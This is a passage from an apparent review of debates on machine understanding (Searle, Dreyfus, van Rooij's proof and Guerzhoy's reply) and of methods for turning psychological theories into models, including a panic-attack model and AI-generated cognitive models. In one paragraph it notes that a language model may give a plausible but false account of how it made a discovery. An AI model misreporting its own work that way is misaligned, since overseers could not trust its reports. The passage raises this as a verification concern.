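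In 1992 Dreyfus reissued the book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. By then he accepted that neural networks avoided his objection to explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human needs and something like a human body. This claim is about how machines do things, so a score on an ability test can't refute it. The networks that judged pictures by texture where people judged by shape are some evidence for it, although retraining removed much of the difference.

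### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the machine performs. Searle imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions in English for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

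A better chatbot does not refute Searle's argument, because he assumed that the machine's answers were already perfect. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain to be one that does. But he held that its thinking depends on its physical powers as well as on any program it might be running.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either, but the speaker does. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics replied that his head might then contain two minds, one of which understood Chinese.

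The scale of the program also makes Searle's intuition hard to trust. Llama 3.1 70B, the model behind Centaur, needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. Someone doing one operation per second without rest would take about 4,400 years to produce it. Few people can have a reliable intuition about a process like that, although its scale does not show that the system would understand anything. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it leaves open whether something else in the room could understand it.

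Harnad defends a similar conclusion without relying on the Chinese room. A simulated furnace does not heat a house, and a simulated heart does not pump blood, even if the simulation perfectly explains how furnaces or hearts work. He argues that thinking may be like heating, in that simulating it does not produce it. People overlook this possibility because anyone can see that a simulated planet is not moving, but only the thinker can observe what it feels like to think.

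The philosopher David Chalmers argued against such views by imagining that someone replaces the parts of a brain, one at a time, with computer parts that do the same job. If experience depended on the material, switching between the original parts and the replacements would change the person's experience back and forth. But the person could never notice, because their behaviour would stay the same. Chalmers found this implausible. Harnad replies that the person can't report a change only because Chalmers has stipulated that behaviour stays the same, so Chalmers assumes what he is supposed to show.

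Harnad's comparison with a simulated furnace, which gives no real heat, does not settle the question either, because a simulated calculator does give real answers. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding is more like heat or more like arithmetic, and no test of performance can decide between them.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

Unlike most sceptics, van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that does what she wants must exist, and her problem is to find it.

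In the formal version, each situation s is a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Ingenia draws examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The right side, |B_s| ÷ |B|, is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, the right side is 1%.

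The extra margin, ε(n), can be tiny and may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 digits long, the program would have to be right only 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method needs only an equally small chance of finding such a program.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara showed that this is intractable, meaning that any method would take an astronomical time once the strings were long enough. The proof then runs as follows:

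1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could do so. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
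5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

So there is no fast method for solving Ingenia's problem. Like most proofs of this kind, this one assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in an enormous number of situations. They argue that building the mind one ability at a time will not help, because engineers who could then combine the parts quickly would have solved the intractable problem. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

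### Where the proof goes wrong

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at the second step, and the journal that published the proof has since published his reply. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method could be good at learning from human behaviour and still be useless on Hirahara's strings. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s.

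He supports this by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", so the proof would show that machines can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done since 2012. It would also show that machines can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

School timetables give a more familiar example of the same mistake. Finding a timetable that satisfies every constraint is intractable in general, but it may still be easy for a school with three teachers. A proof of the claim about human intelligence would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

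Guerzhoy considers how one might prove this. People can encrypt messages by carrying out complicated procedures with pen and paper, and nobody could learn to predict a well-encrypted message without the key. But the pattern may become easy to learn if the data include the steps on the paper, and if the data leave out the key, the task becomes impossible for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit some kinds of data especially well, as certain networks suit photographs.

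Ingenia's target is also very low. If behaviours are strings of a hundred letters, almost none of them are sensible replies to a question, so a random choice almost never succeeds. A chatbot that gives a sensible reply even half the time does far better than chance. Language models clearly meet the target for ordinary conversation, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet it. They could answer that the proof is about situations of growing complexity, and that learning might still become unmanageable at higher levels of complexity. But the proof does not establish how complex a situation has to be before that happens, so it can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

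Oude Maatman's warning about what formal statements leave open applies here, because the letter D stood for two different things. But the flaw was found without running a program, and Guerzhoy points out that he could identify it because van Rooij and colleagues had stated their argument formally.

Their objection to the claim that human-level AI is inevitable still holds. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this claim either, and he says he has not shown that machines can learn to be human-like.

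Proofs of this kind also work better against exactly stated theories. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* describes models of how languages evolve, in which simulated learners usually handle no more than four words and four meanings. Marieke Woensdregt and colleagues proved that the learning procedure in one class of these models is intractable, so it cannot scale up to a real language.

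Scale matters because the number of possible vocabularies grows very quickly. If a vocabulary is a table showing which words can have which meanings, there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible vocabularies with four words and four meanings. With 20 of each, there are 2^400, or about 10^120. No procedure could consider them all in practice, and the proof shows that no shortcut will always work. In this case, a model that ran successfully had made a theory look better than it was.

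### What trained systems do to Deutsch's test

A program that can hold a conversation is no longer good evidence that its makers know how conversation works. It would have been good evidence when programmers wrote all of a program's rules by hand. The engineers behind a language model write a learning procedure and choose the network's general structure, but the model's ability to converse depends on billions of numbers set by training. The engineers may understand conversation no better than they did before they built the model.

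This is consistent with Deutsch's test, which makes being able to program an ability necessary but not sufficient for understanding it. But it makes the test less useful to outsiders, who can no longer treat a working program as a sign that someone understands the ability. When Deutsch states the test, he does not say whether training a network counts as programming.

Van Rooij and colleagues use the term "makeism" for the view that people can build a mind and that building one is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that building one is also necessary, which is close to Deutsch's test. Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism mainly because of their proof, but trained systems provide a better reason to doubt that building a mind is enough to explain it.

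Harnad wrote that any model that could pass his lifelong robot test would have explained human abilities "fully and causally". But engineers who trained such a robot could record every number inside it and still not know how it recognises a friend or plans a journey.

Someone can still understand a trained system after building it. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, without giving it a method. (On an ordinary clock, 9 plus 5 is 2.) They then found that it represented the numbers as angles and combined them, much like turning the hand of a clock. To check this, they removed parts of the network's calculation and saw whether it failed as expected. By then they could have written a program that used the same method, so they passed Deutsch's test for this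 small ability.

Deutsch holds that nobody can test whether a machine has general intelligence the way they test a piece of software, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He says that people do more than turn prompts into output because they choose their own motivations, and that we know they are generally intelligent "by telling their story".

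Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

Researchers would need to check a model's explanation of how it made a discovery, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce a plausible explanation even when it is false. They could compare the explanation with records of what the model had tried, and find out whether someone had given the model the problem.

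Even if the story were true, it would show only that GPT-8 was generally intelligent. If its makers had trained it without knowing how it came to be creative, they would have built a creative machine before anyone understood creativity. Deutsch's test allows for this, but judging by his book, he seems to have expected the understanding to come first.

### Copying a brain

Engineers might also build a mind by copying a brain, without a theory of intelligence. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, who doubts that machines can understand anything, describes the usual reasoning that if a computer can model the brain well enough, it should be possible to program it to act like a mind.

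Deutsch gave a more general argument in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. He holds that the laws of physics allow a computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. Anyone who says it can never be built has to explain why this principle fails for brains, or why imitating a brain is not enough. But the argument gives no date or method. Fodor, quoted by van Rooij and colleagues, warned that possibility in principle is of no practical use.

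The most complete attempts so far involve the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues reported a simulation based on the map. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up incoming signals, gradually losing charge, and firing when it reaches a threshold. The map determines which neurons affect each other and how strongly.

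When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that detect sugar in their simulation, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. The simulation also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. This was a fairly risky test because the researchers could adjust very few numbers in the model to fit the results.

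But the simulation reproduced only part of what a fly's brain does. It left out hormones, direct electrical connections between neurons, most differences between types of neuron, and learning. Its neurons were inactive until someone switched them on, whereas many real neurons are always active.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated body, and some people described the result as a fly uploaded to a computer. Critics objected that the brain model supplied only a few general commands and that separate software worked out how to move the legs. If so, the lifelike walking was not evidence that anyone had copied the part of the fly that controls walking.

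A wiring map by itself has not been enough to reproduce the behavior of even a much simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that does everything the worm does. A map shows which neurons are connected but not how each one responds.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) filled this gap for part of the fly's visual system by adding a hypothesis about what that part is for. They took the connections from a map and trained the unknown numbers until the model could detect motion. The model's neurons then behaved much as real neurons had in 26 earlier studies, although the researchers had not trained it on recordings from neurons.

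A complete simulation of a human brain would presumably do things the way people do, because it would copy the process itself, but its makers might still be unable to explain how it worked. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that the link between brain activity and behaviour may be too complex for anyone to reduce one to the other. The makers would have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they could damage any part, repair it and try again, but Jonas and Kording could do the same with their simulated chip, and it did not reveal how the chip worked.

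## How a prose theory is turned into a tested model

Most psychologists have theories in prose but no working models of them. Several groups have published step-by-step methods for turning such a theory into a model. Guest and Martin's method starts from a framework. The newer methods start from whatever the theorist wants to explain, but they differ on what that should be.

### Starting from an established pattern

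*Theory Construction Methodology* (Borsboom, van der Maas and colleagues, 2021) sets out five steps for turning a prose theory into a tested model. Its example is a theory of intelligence that van der Maas and others published in 2006.

The first step is to choose phenomena to explain, meaning stable patterns that appear in many data sets. In intelligence research, the best-known is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on every other kind. Borsboom and colleagues want theorists to pick patterns that are well established, even dull. They consider theorising about how telepathy works a waste of effort, for instance, because there is no good evidence that it happens.

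The next step is to write a "prototheory", a verbal sketch of principles that would make the phenomena unsurprising. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that scores on different tests are linked because a single general intelligence contributes to all of them. Van der Maas instead borrowed an idea from ecology, where some species help each other to grow. His mutualism theory proposes that mental abilities may do the same, so that a larger vocabulary makes it easier for a child to learn arithmetic, and vice versa.

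In the third step, the theorist turns the sketch into equations or a simulation. Van der Maas and his colleagues adapted equations that ecologists use for interacting species. With only two abilities, x and y, these settle at

x = K + My and y = L + Mx

where K and L are the levels the abilities would reach separately, and M is how much each helps the other. Suppose that K and L vary equally between people and are completely unrelated. The correlation between x and y is then 2M ÷ (1 + M²). If M is 0.2, it is 0.38, although the model contains no general intelligence at all.

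The fourth step is to check whether the model produces the phenomena. It produced the links between tests at once, but other phenomena took several rounds of revision, including the way tests form clusters and the way genetic differences account for more of the variation in IQ as children grow up. The modellers had to change the shape of the growth curves, let people differ in their upper limits, and specify which abilities help which.

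Finally, the theorist judges the theory as a whole. Borsboom and colleagues put more weight on how much it explains, and how simply, than on whether it predicts new results. They admit that mutualism needs many parameters to explain a few simple facts.

The fourth step is not a severe test, because the modellers revised the equations until they produced all the chosen phenomena, and Spearman's theory also explains why test scores are correlated. A successful new prediction is better evidence. If abilities strengthen each other, people who are ahead in one should later improve faster in another. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues found that, among 785 adolescents and young adults, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary.

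### Starting from an ability

When run, the mutualism model produces the pattern it is meant to explain, but it could not answer any question on an IQ test. Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio would see this as a sign that its designers chose the wrong thing to explain. In *Theory Before the Test* (2021), they argue that psychologists have concentrated on effects, such as differences between groups or links between scores, and neglected the abilities that psychology ought to explain.

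Their method begins at Marr's top level. The theorist describes an ability as a function, stating what information goes in and what comes out. Before running any experiment, the theorist asks whether the description is coherent, whether anything could compute it, and whether a brain could do so in a reasonable time. If any answer is no, the theorist revises the description and checks it again. They call this the theoretical cycle.

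One theory of how people decide what to believe holds that they accept whichever beliefs fit together best. A theorist could specify this theory as a model that takes as input a list of beliefs and a record of which pairs support or contradict each other. The model's output would be a division into accepted and rejected beliefs that satisfies as many of these relations as possible.

The description is coherent and a computer can carry it out, but the number of possible divisions doubles with each added belief. Ten beliefs allow 1,024 divisions, and 60 allow more than a billion billion. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt showed in 1998 that the problem is intractable in general, so there is probably no shortcut that always works. A theorist who wants to keep the idea has to weaken it, perhaps by claiming that people find a fairly good division, or that real beliefs form small groups that can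 be settled separately. Each version predicts different mistakes, so the theorist has improved the theory before anyone has collected data.

A problem that is intractable in general may be easy for the inputs people encounter, so the flaw in van Rooij's proof about human-like AI could also arise here.

van Rooij, in *Good theories are possible*, a conference talk, blames the neglect of this work on the view that science advances only by deriving predictions and testing them. Borsboom and colleagues make almost the same complaint, so the two camps agree that psychologists test too early. They differ over what should come before the test. Borsboom and colleagues want a robust pattern in data, and advise theorists to work with experimenters who can judge which patterns are real. Van Rooij and Baggio think a theorist can start from an ability that everyone knows people have, such as understanding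 a sentence, and can reject some theories of it without any new data.

Borsboom and colleagues' approach is closer to van Rooij and Baggio's than it looks, because they note that the phenomenon to be explained may itself be an ability. For theories of intelligence, van Rooij and Baggio have the better starting point, since a theory could explain every correlation between test scores without explaining how anyone solves a problem. Van Rooij and Baggio's method is less useful for studying why people differ, which is a question about patterns.

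Oude Maatman objects to the word "prototheory" because it implies that a theory in words is only a stage on the way to a real one. He also points out that van Rooij and Baggio's method depends on the disputed view that mental abilities are computations. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept that an uncomputable theory is false. He thinks the published methods mostly explain how to formalise a theory and give little help with defining its concepts.

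### Bringing in the measures

Ivan Grahek, Mark Schaller and Jennifer Tackett come closest to answering that complaint. In *Anatomy of a Psychological Theory* (2021), they compare computational modelling with construct validation and propose combining them. Psychologists usually treat the two as belonging to separate research traditions.

Construct validation tests whether an instrument measures what its name suggests. A researcher with a questionnaire about fear of bodily sensations might first predict, for example, that scores will be related to how alarming people find a racing heart but not to their vocabulary. If the scores follow the expected pattern, the researcher has some reason to trust them. A modeller works on how fear changes from minute to minute and how it affects behaviour, which is a different part of the theory.

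The two traditions have complementary strengths and weaknesses. A well-validated questionnaire can belong to a theory too vague to predict what happens next, and a precise model can contain a variable that nobody knows how to measure. A model also gives researchers more ways to validate a measure, because it predicts how the measure should change over time as well as which other scores it should resemble.

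### A vicious circle in equations

The clearest and most thorough example of turning a verbal theory into a program concerns panic attacks rather than intelligence. In the theory, which the psychologist David Clark proposed in 1986, someone notices a bodily sensation, such as a fast heartbeat, and takes it as a sign of danger, perhaps a heart attack. The fear makes the heart beat faster, which seems to confirm the danger, and the cycle continues until it becomes a panic attack.

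The prose theory that arousal and fear increase each other leaves open how much a given amount of one increases the other. Robinaugh and colleagues programmed four versions, in which each of the two effects was either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Only one version produced panic attacks. In that version, fear raises arousal in a straight line, but arousal hardly affects fear until arousal approaches a threshold. When both effects were straight lines, a push to the simulated person's arousal caused moderate fear that never went away, and everyday variation caused constant large swings.

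They chose the S-shaped curve because people's arousal rises and falls all day without frightening them. They also found that hardly anyone had measured the shape of either effect.

The full model appeared in *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024), by Donald Robinaugh and others. It has nine variables:

| Variable | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| A | Arousal, with 0 as the person's normal level |
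| T | Perceived threat, from 0 to 1 |
| N | Random variation in arousal, for example from coffee |
| H | The body's own regulation, which brings high arousal down |
| E | Escape, meaning anything the person does to get away from the danger |
| S | The belief that arousal is dangerous |
| X | How much threat the person thinks they can bear without escaping |
| V | Avoidance of situations that might bring on an attack |
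| C | Whether the person is in a situation where an attack would seem worse |

The online supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, gives every equation and setting. Two equations form Clark's circle:

change in A per minute = 0.5 × (T + N − H − A)

change in T per minute = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(A − 0.25E − m))) − T

The first equation moves arousal towards the level of threat, plus any random push, minus the body's regulation. The second contains the S-shaped curve, where k sets the steepness and the midpoint, m, is the arousal at which threat moves towards half its maximum. Outside a feared situation, m is 0.25^S, so it is 1 for someone who thinks arousal is harmless (S = 0), 0.5 at the default setting (S = 0.5), and 0.25 for someone convinced that arousal is dangerous (S = 1). At the default setting, arousal of 0.1 leads to a threat of about 0.001, 0.4 to about 0.16, and 0.6 to about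 0.84.

Clark's circle explains how an attack builds up but not why it ends. The modellers therefore had to add a variable, H, which starts to grow when arousal nears 0.4. At the default setting, arousal must stay high for about six minutes before H is strong enough to break the circle, if nothing else is pushing arousal up.

### How one attack leads to another

The remaining equations describe learning, which happens once a day. If the person was not very frightened that day, their beliefs stay the same. If they were frightened and escaped, S moves a quarter of the way towards the highest threat they felt, and X falls by a quarter. If they were frightened and did not escape, S falls by a tenth and X moves a tenth of the way towards that highest threat.

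The table shows someone who starts at the default settings and has attacks on three days, reaching the maximum threat and escaping each time. The last column shows how large a lasting push to arousal would need to be to set off another attack, ignoring the body's regulation.

| Days with attacks | Belief that arousal is dangerous (S) | Threat the person can bear (X) | Avoidance (V) | Push needed |
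|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

After three attacks, a push less than half as large is enough to trigger another, and the person has begun to avoid a lot. Avoidance makes attacks less likely, but it also preserves the belief, because S can fall only on a frightening day. Undoing the effect of the three attacks takes five frightening days without escape. Therapists aim for roughly this in exposure therapy, when they encourage patients to stay with the fear.

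The equations could also explain why some people have panic attacks but never develop panic disorder. Even at maximum threat, someone whose X is above about 0.6 does not escape enough to count, so each attack makes them less afraid of the next, while someone at the default of 0.5 gets worse. Clark's prose does not include X, so it is hard to see how anyone could have found this dividing line from it.

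According to the 2024 paper, the model could explain five basic phenomena of panic disorder. A 2019 preprint of an earlier version, *Advancing the Network Theory of Mental Disorders* by Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Waldorp, listed the typical course of an attack, the onset of the disorder, the success of cognitive behavioural therapy and differences in how prone people are to attacks. In *Improving treatments for mental disorders using computational models*, Ryan, Haslbeck and Robinaugh later used a model of panic disorder to simulate a trial that tests the separate components of this therapy. They identified a common reason for treatment to fail, which would be slow and expensive to look for in patients.

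The simulations also exposed shortcomings in theories of panic disorder and gaps in the evidence. Robinaugh and his co-authors responded with a list of research to do, including better descriptions of how panic unfolds and tests of phenomena that the model predicts but nobody has looked for. One apparent weakness of the equations is that S can fall only through a frightening day, so a doctor's explanation that a fast heartbeat is harmless could never make a simulated patient less afraid. To simulate that part of therapy, a modeller has to change S directly.

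Publishing the code also lets readers catch mistakes. The supplement describes the random variation in N as coming from a standard normal distribution, which has a spread of 1, but the code uses a smaller spread that depends on avoidance. Complete avoidance reduces the typical size of the variation by a third in the prose description and by more than half in the code. A reader who rebuilt the model from the prose alone would unknowingly get a different model of avoidance.

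### What the numbers are attached to

Oude Maatman cites the work of Robinaugh and his colleagues as an example of how formal modelling can draw attention towards the mathematics and away from the measurements.

The model's most interesting claim about who becomes ill is that the dividing line is at 0.6, but no instrument measures a person's X on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers could ask people how much fear they can bear, but they would not know whether "quite a lot" meant 0.5 or 0.7. The line also depends on settings that the modellers chose, such as how much escape is enough to count. If they had required twice as much, the line would be at 0.5, and the default person would be on the border between getting worse and recovering.

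van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues, in *Productive Explanation*, propose criteria that help to sort out which of the model's results to take seriously. They ask how precise an explanation is, how robust it is, and how relevant to the evidence. The claim that attacks require some kind of threshold is fairly robust, at least among the four versions that Robinaugh and colleagues compared. The exact position of the line between illness and recovery is not.

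Oude Maatman's objection is strong against using the model to predict what will happen to a particular patient. It is weaker against the finding that two straight-line effects cannot produce a panic attack, because that is a fact about Clark's theory and would be true even if nobody could measure fear. The model also provides a specific test for Grahek and colleagues' kind of validation. A measure of X should fall after an attack that ends in escape and rise after one that does not. If a questionnaire does neither, either it is measuring something else or the model is wrong.

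### Models written by AI

Building the panic model took years. The preprint appeared in 2019 and the journal article in 2024. For simpler tasks, AI systems can now write cognitive models in a small fraction of that time.

Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind had built to search for new mathematical results. They used data from people, rats and fruit flies, all of which had to choose repeatedly between options and learn which ones paid off. The search works like selective breeding:

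1. A language model reads some existing programs and writes a new one that might describe how the subjects learn.
2. A standard fitting method sets the program's free parameters.
3. The program receives a score for how well it predicts choices.
4. The best programs go back to the language model as examples, and the cycle repeats.

For each of the three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written. The programs are short enough to read, so a psychologist can treat them as hypotheses about how the animal or person learns.

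GeCCo, a system by Milena Rmus and colleagues, works in a similar way but starts with more guidance. The language model receives the task instructions, examples of behaviour and a code template. It proposes several models, then revises them after seeing how well each one predicted people's behaviour. Rmus and colleagues tested GeCCo on four sets of human data, covering decision making, learning, planning and memory. Its programs matched or beat both Centaur and hand-written models.

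These tasks are small, and psychologists had already studied most of them for decades, so the language models were probably trained on text about many of the ideas they used. This makes the programs weaker evidence that an AI system can find a theory where people have none, though it doesn't make the programs themselves worse.

### When programming is cheap

Some psychologists leave theories in prose because they lack the skills and time to program them. Borsboom and colleagues found that students can learn to build a simple model in an eight-week course, and with a language model, building one may take an afternoon. Lack of skills or time is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a theory of learning or choice unprogrammed.

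When programs take little effort to write, researchers can also compare the many ways to program one verbal theory. Nobody would have written all 144 versions of the phonological loop by hand, but an AI system could, and researchers could then see which predictions every version makes. Those predictions follow from the verbal theory itself, so an experiment that contradicted one would count against the theory, whichever version its supporters preferred.

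But a search that can generate thousands of programs will find many that fit, and some may fit only by luck. Suppose a worthless program has a 1% chance of beating the best human-made model on a particular set of data. If a search tries 500 such programs independently, the chance that at least one beats it is over 99%. Researchers therefore need to set aside some data that the search never uses, not even for scoring.

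Some programs cannot be told apart, however much data of the same kind researchers collect. For example, two programs might describe how someone chooses between two slot machines. The first stores a value for each machine. After every play, it halves both values, then adds 0.5 to the value of the machine just played if that machine paid out. The second stores one number, the person's preference for the left machine over the right. After every play, it halves this number, then adds 0.5 if the left machine paid out or subtracts 0.5 if the right one did.

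If the left machine pays out and then the right one does, the first program's values are 0.25 and 0.5, a difference of −0.25. The second program's preference is also −0.25. These two numbers are always equal, so if choices depend only on this difference, both programs predict the same choices for any sequence of plays. Yet the first program implies that people know roughly how good each machine is, and the second that they know only which they prefer. To tell the programs apart, a researcher has to devise a different experiment, such as offering a third machine whose value the person already knows.

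A search that rewards prediction is not designed to find that experiment, and the variable names in its programs don't show what the variables represent. A language model may call a variable "habit" or "confidence" because psychologists' code often contains such names, but the program would predict just as well if the variable were called "q7". Deciding whether the variable corresponds to anything in a person still takes the verbal and experimental work that Oude Maatman asks for. A high score on a task with two slot machines also doesn't show that the same procedure could handle the number of options people face in ordinary life, so van Rooij and Baggio's checks are still needed.

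The panic model suggests that the time saved on programming should go into collecting data. An AI system could write a thousand versions of Clark's circle in a day, each with a different curve relating arousal to fear. Choosing between them would still require someone to measure, minute by minute, how frightened people become as their hearts speed up.
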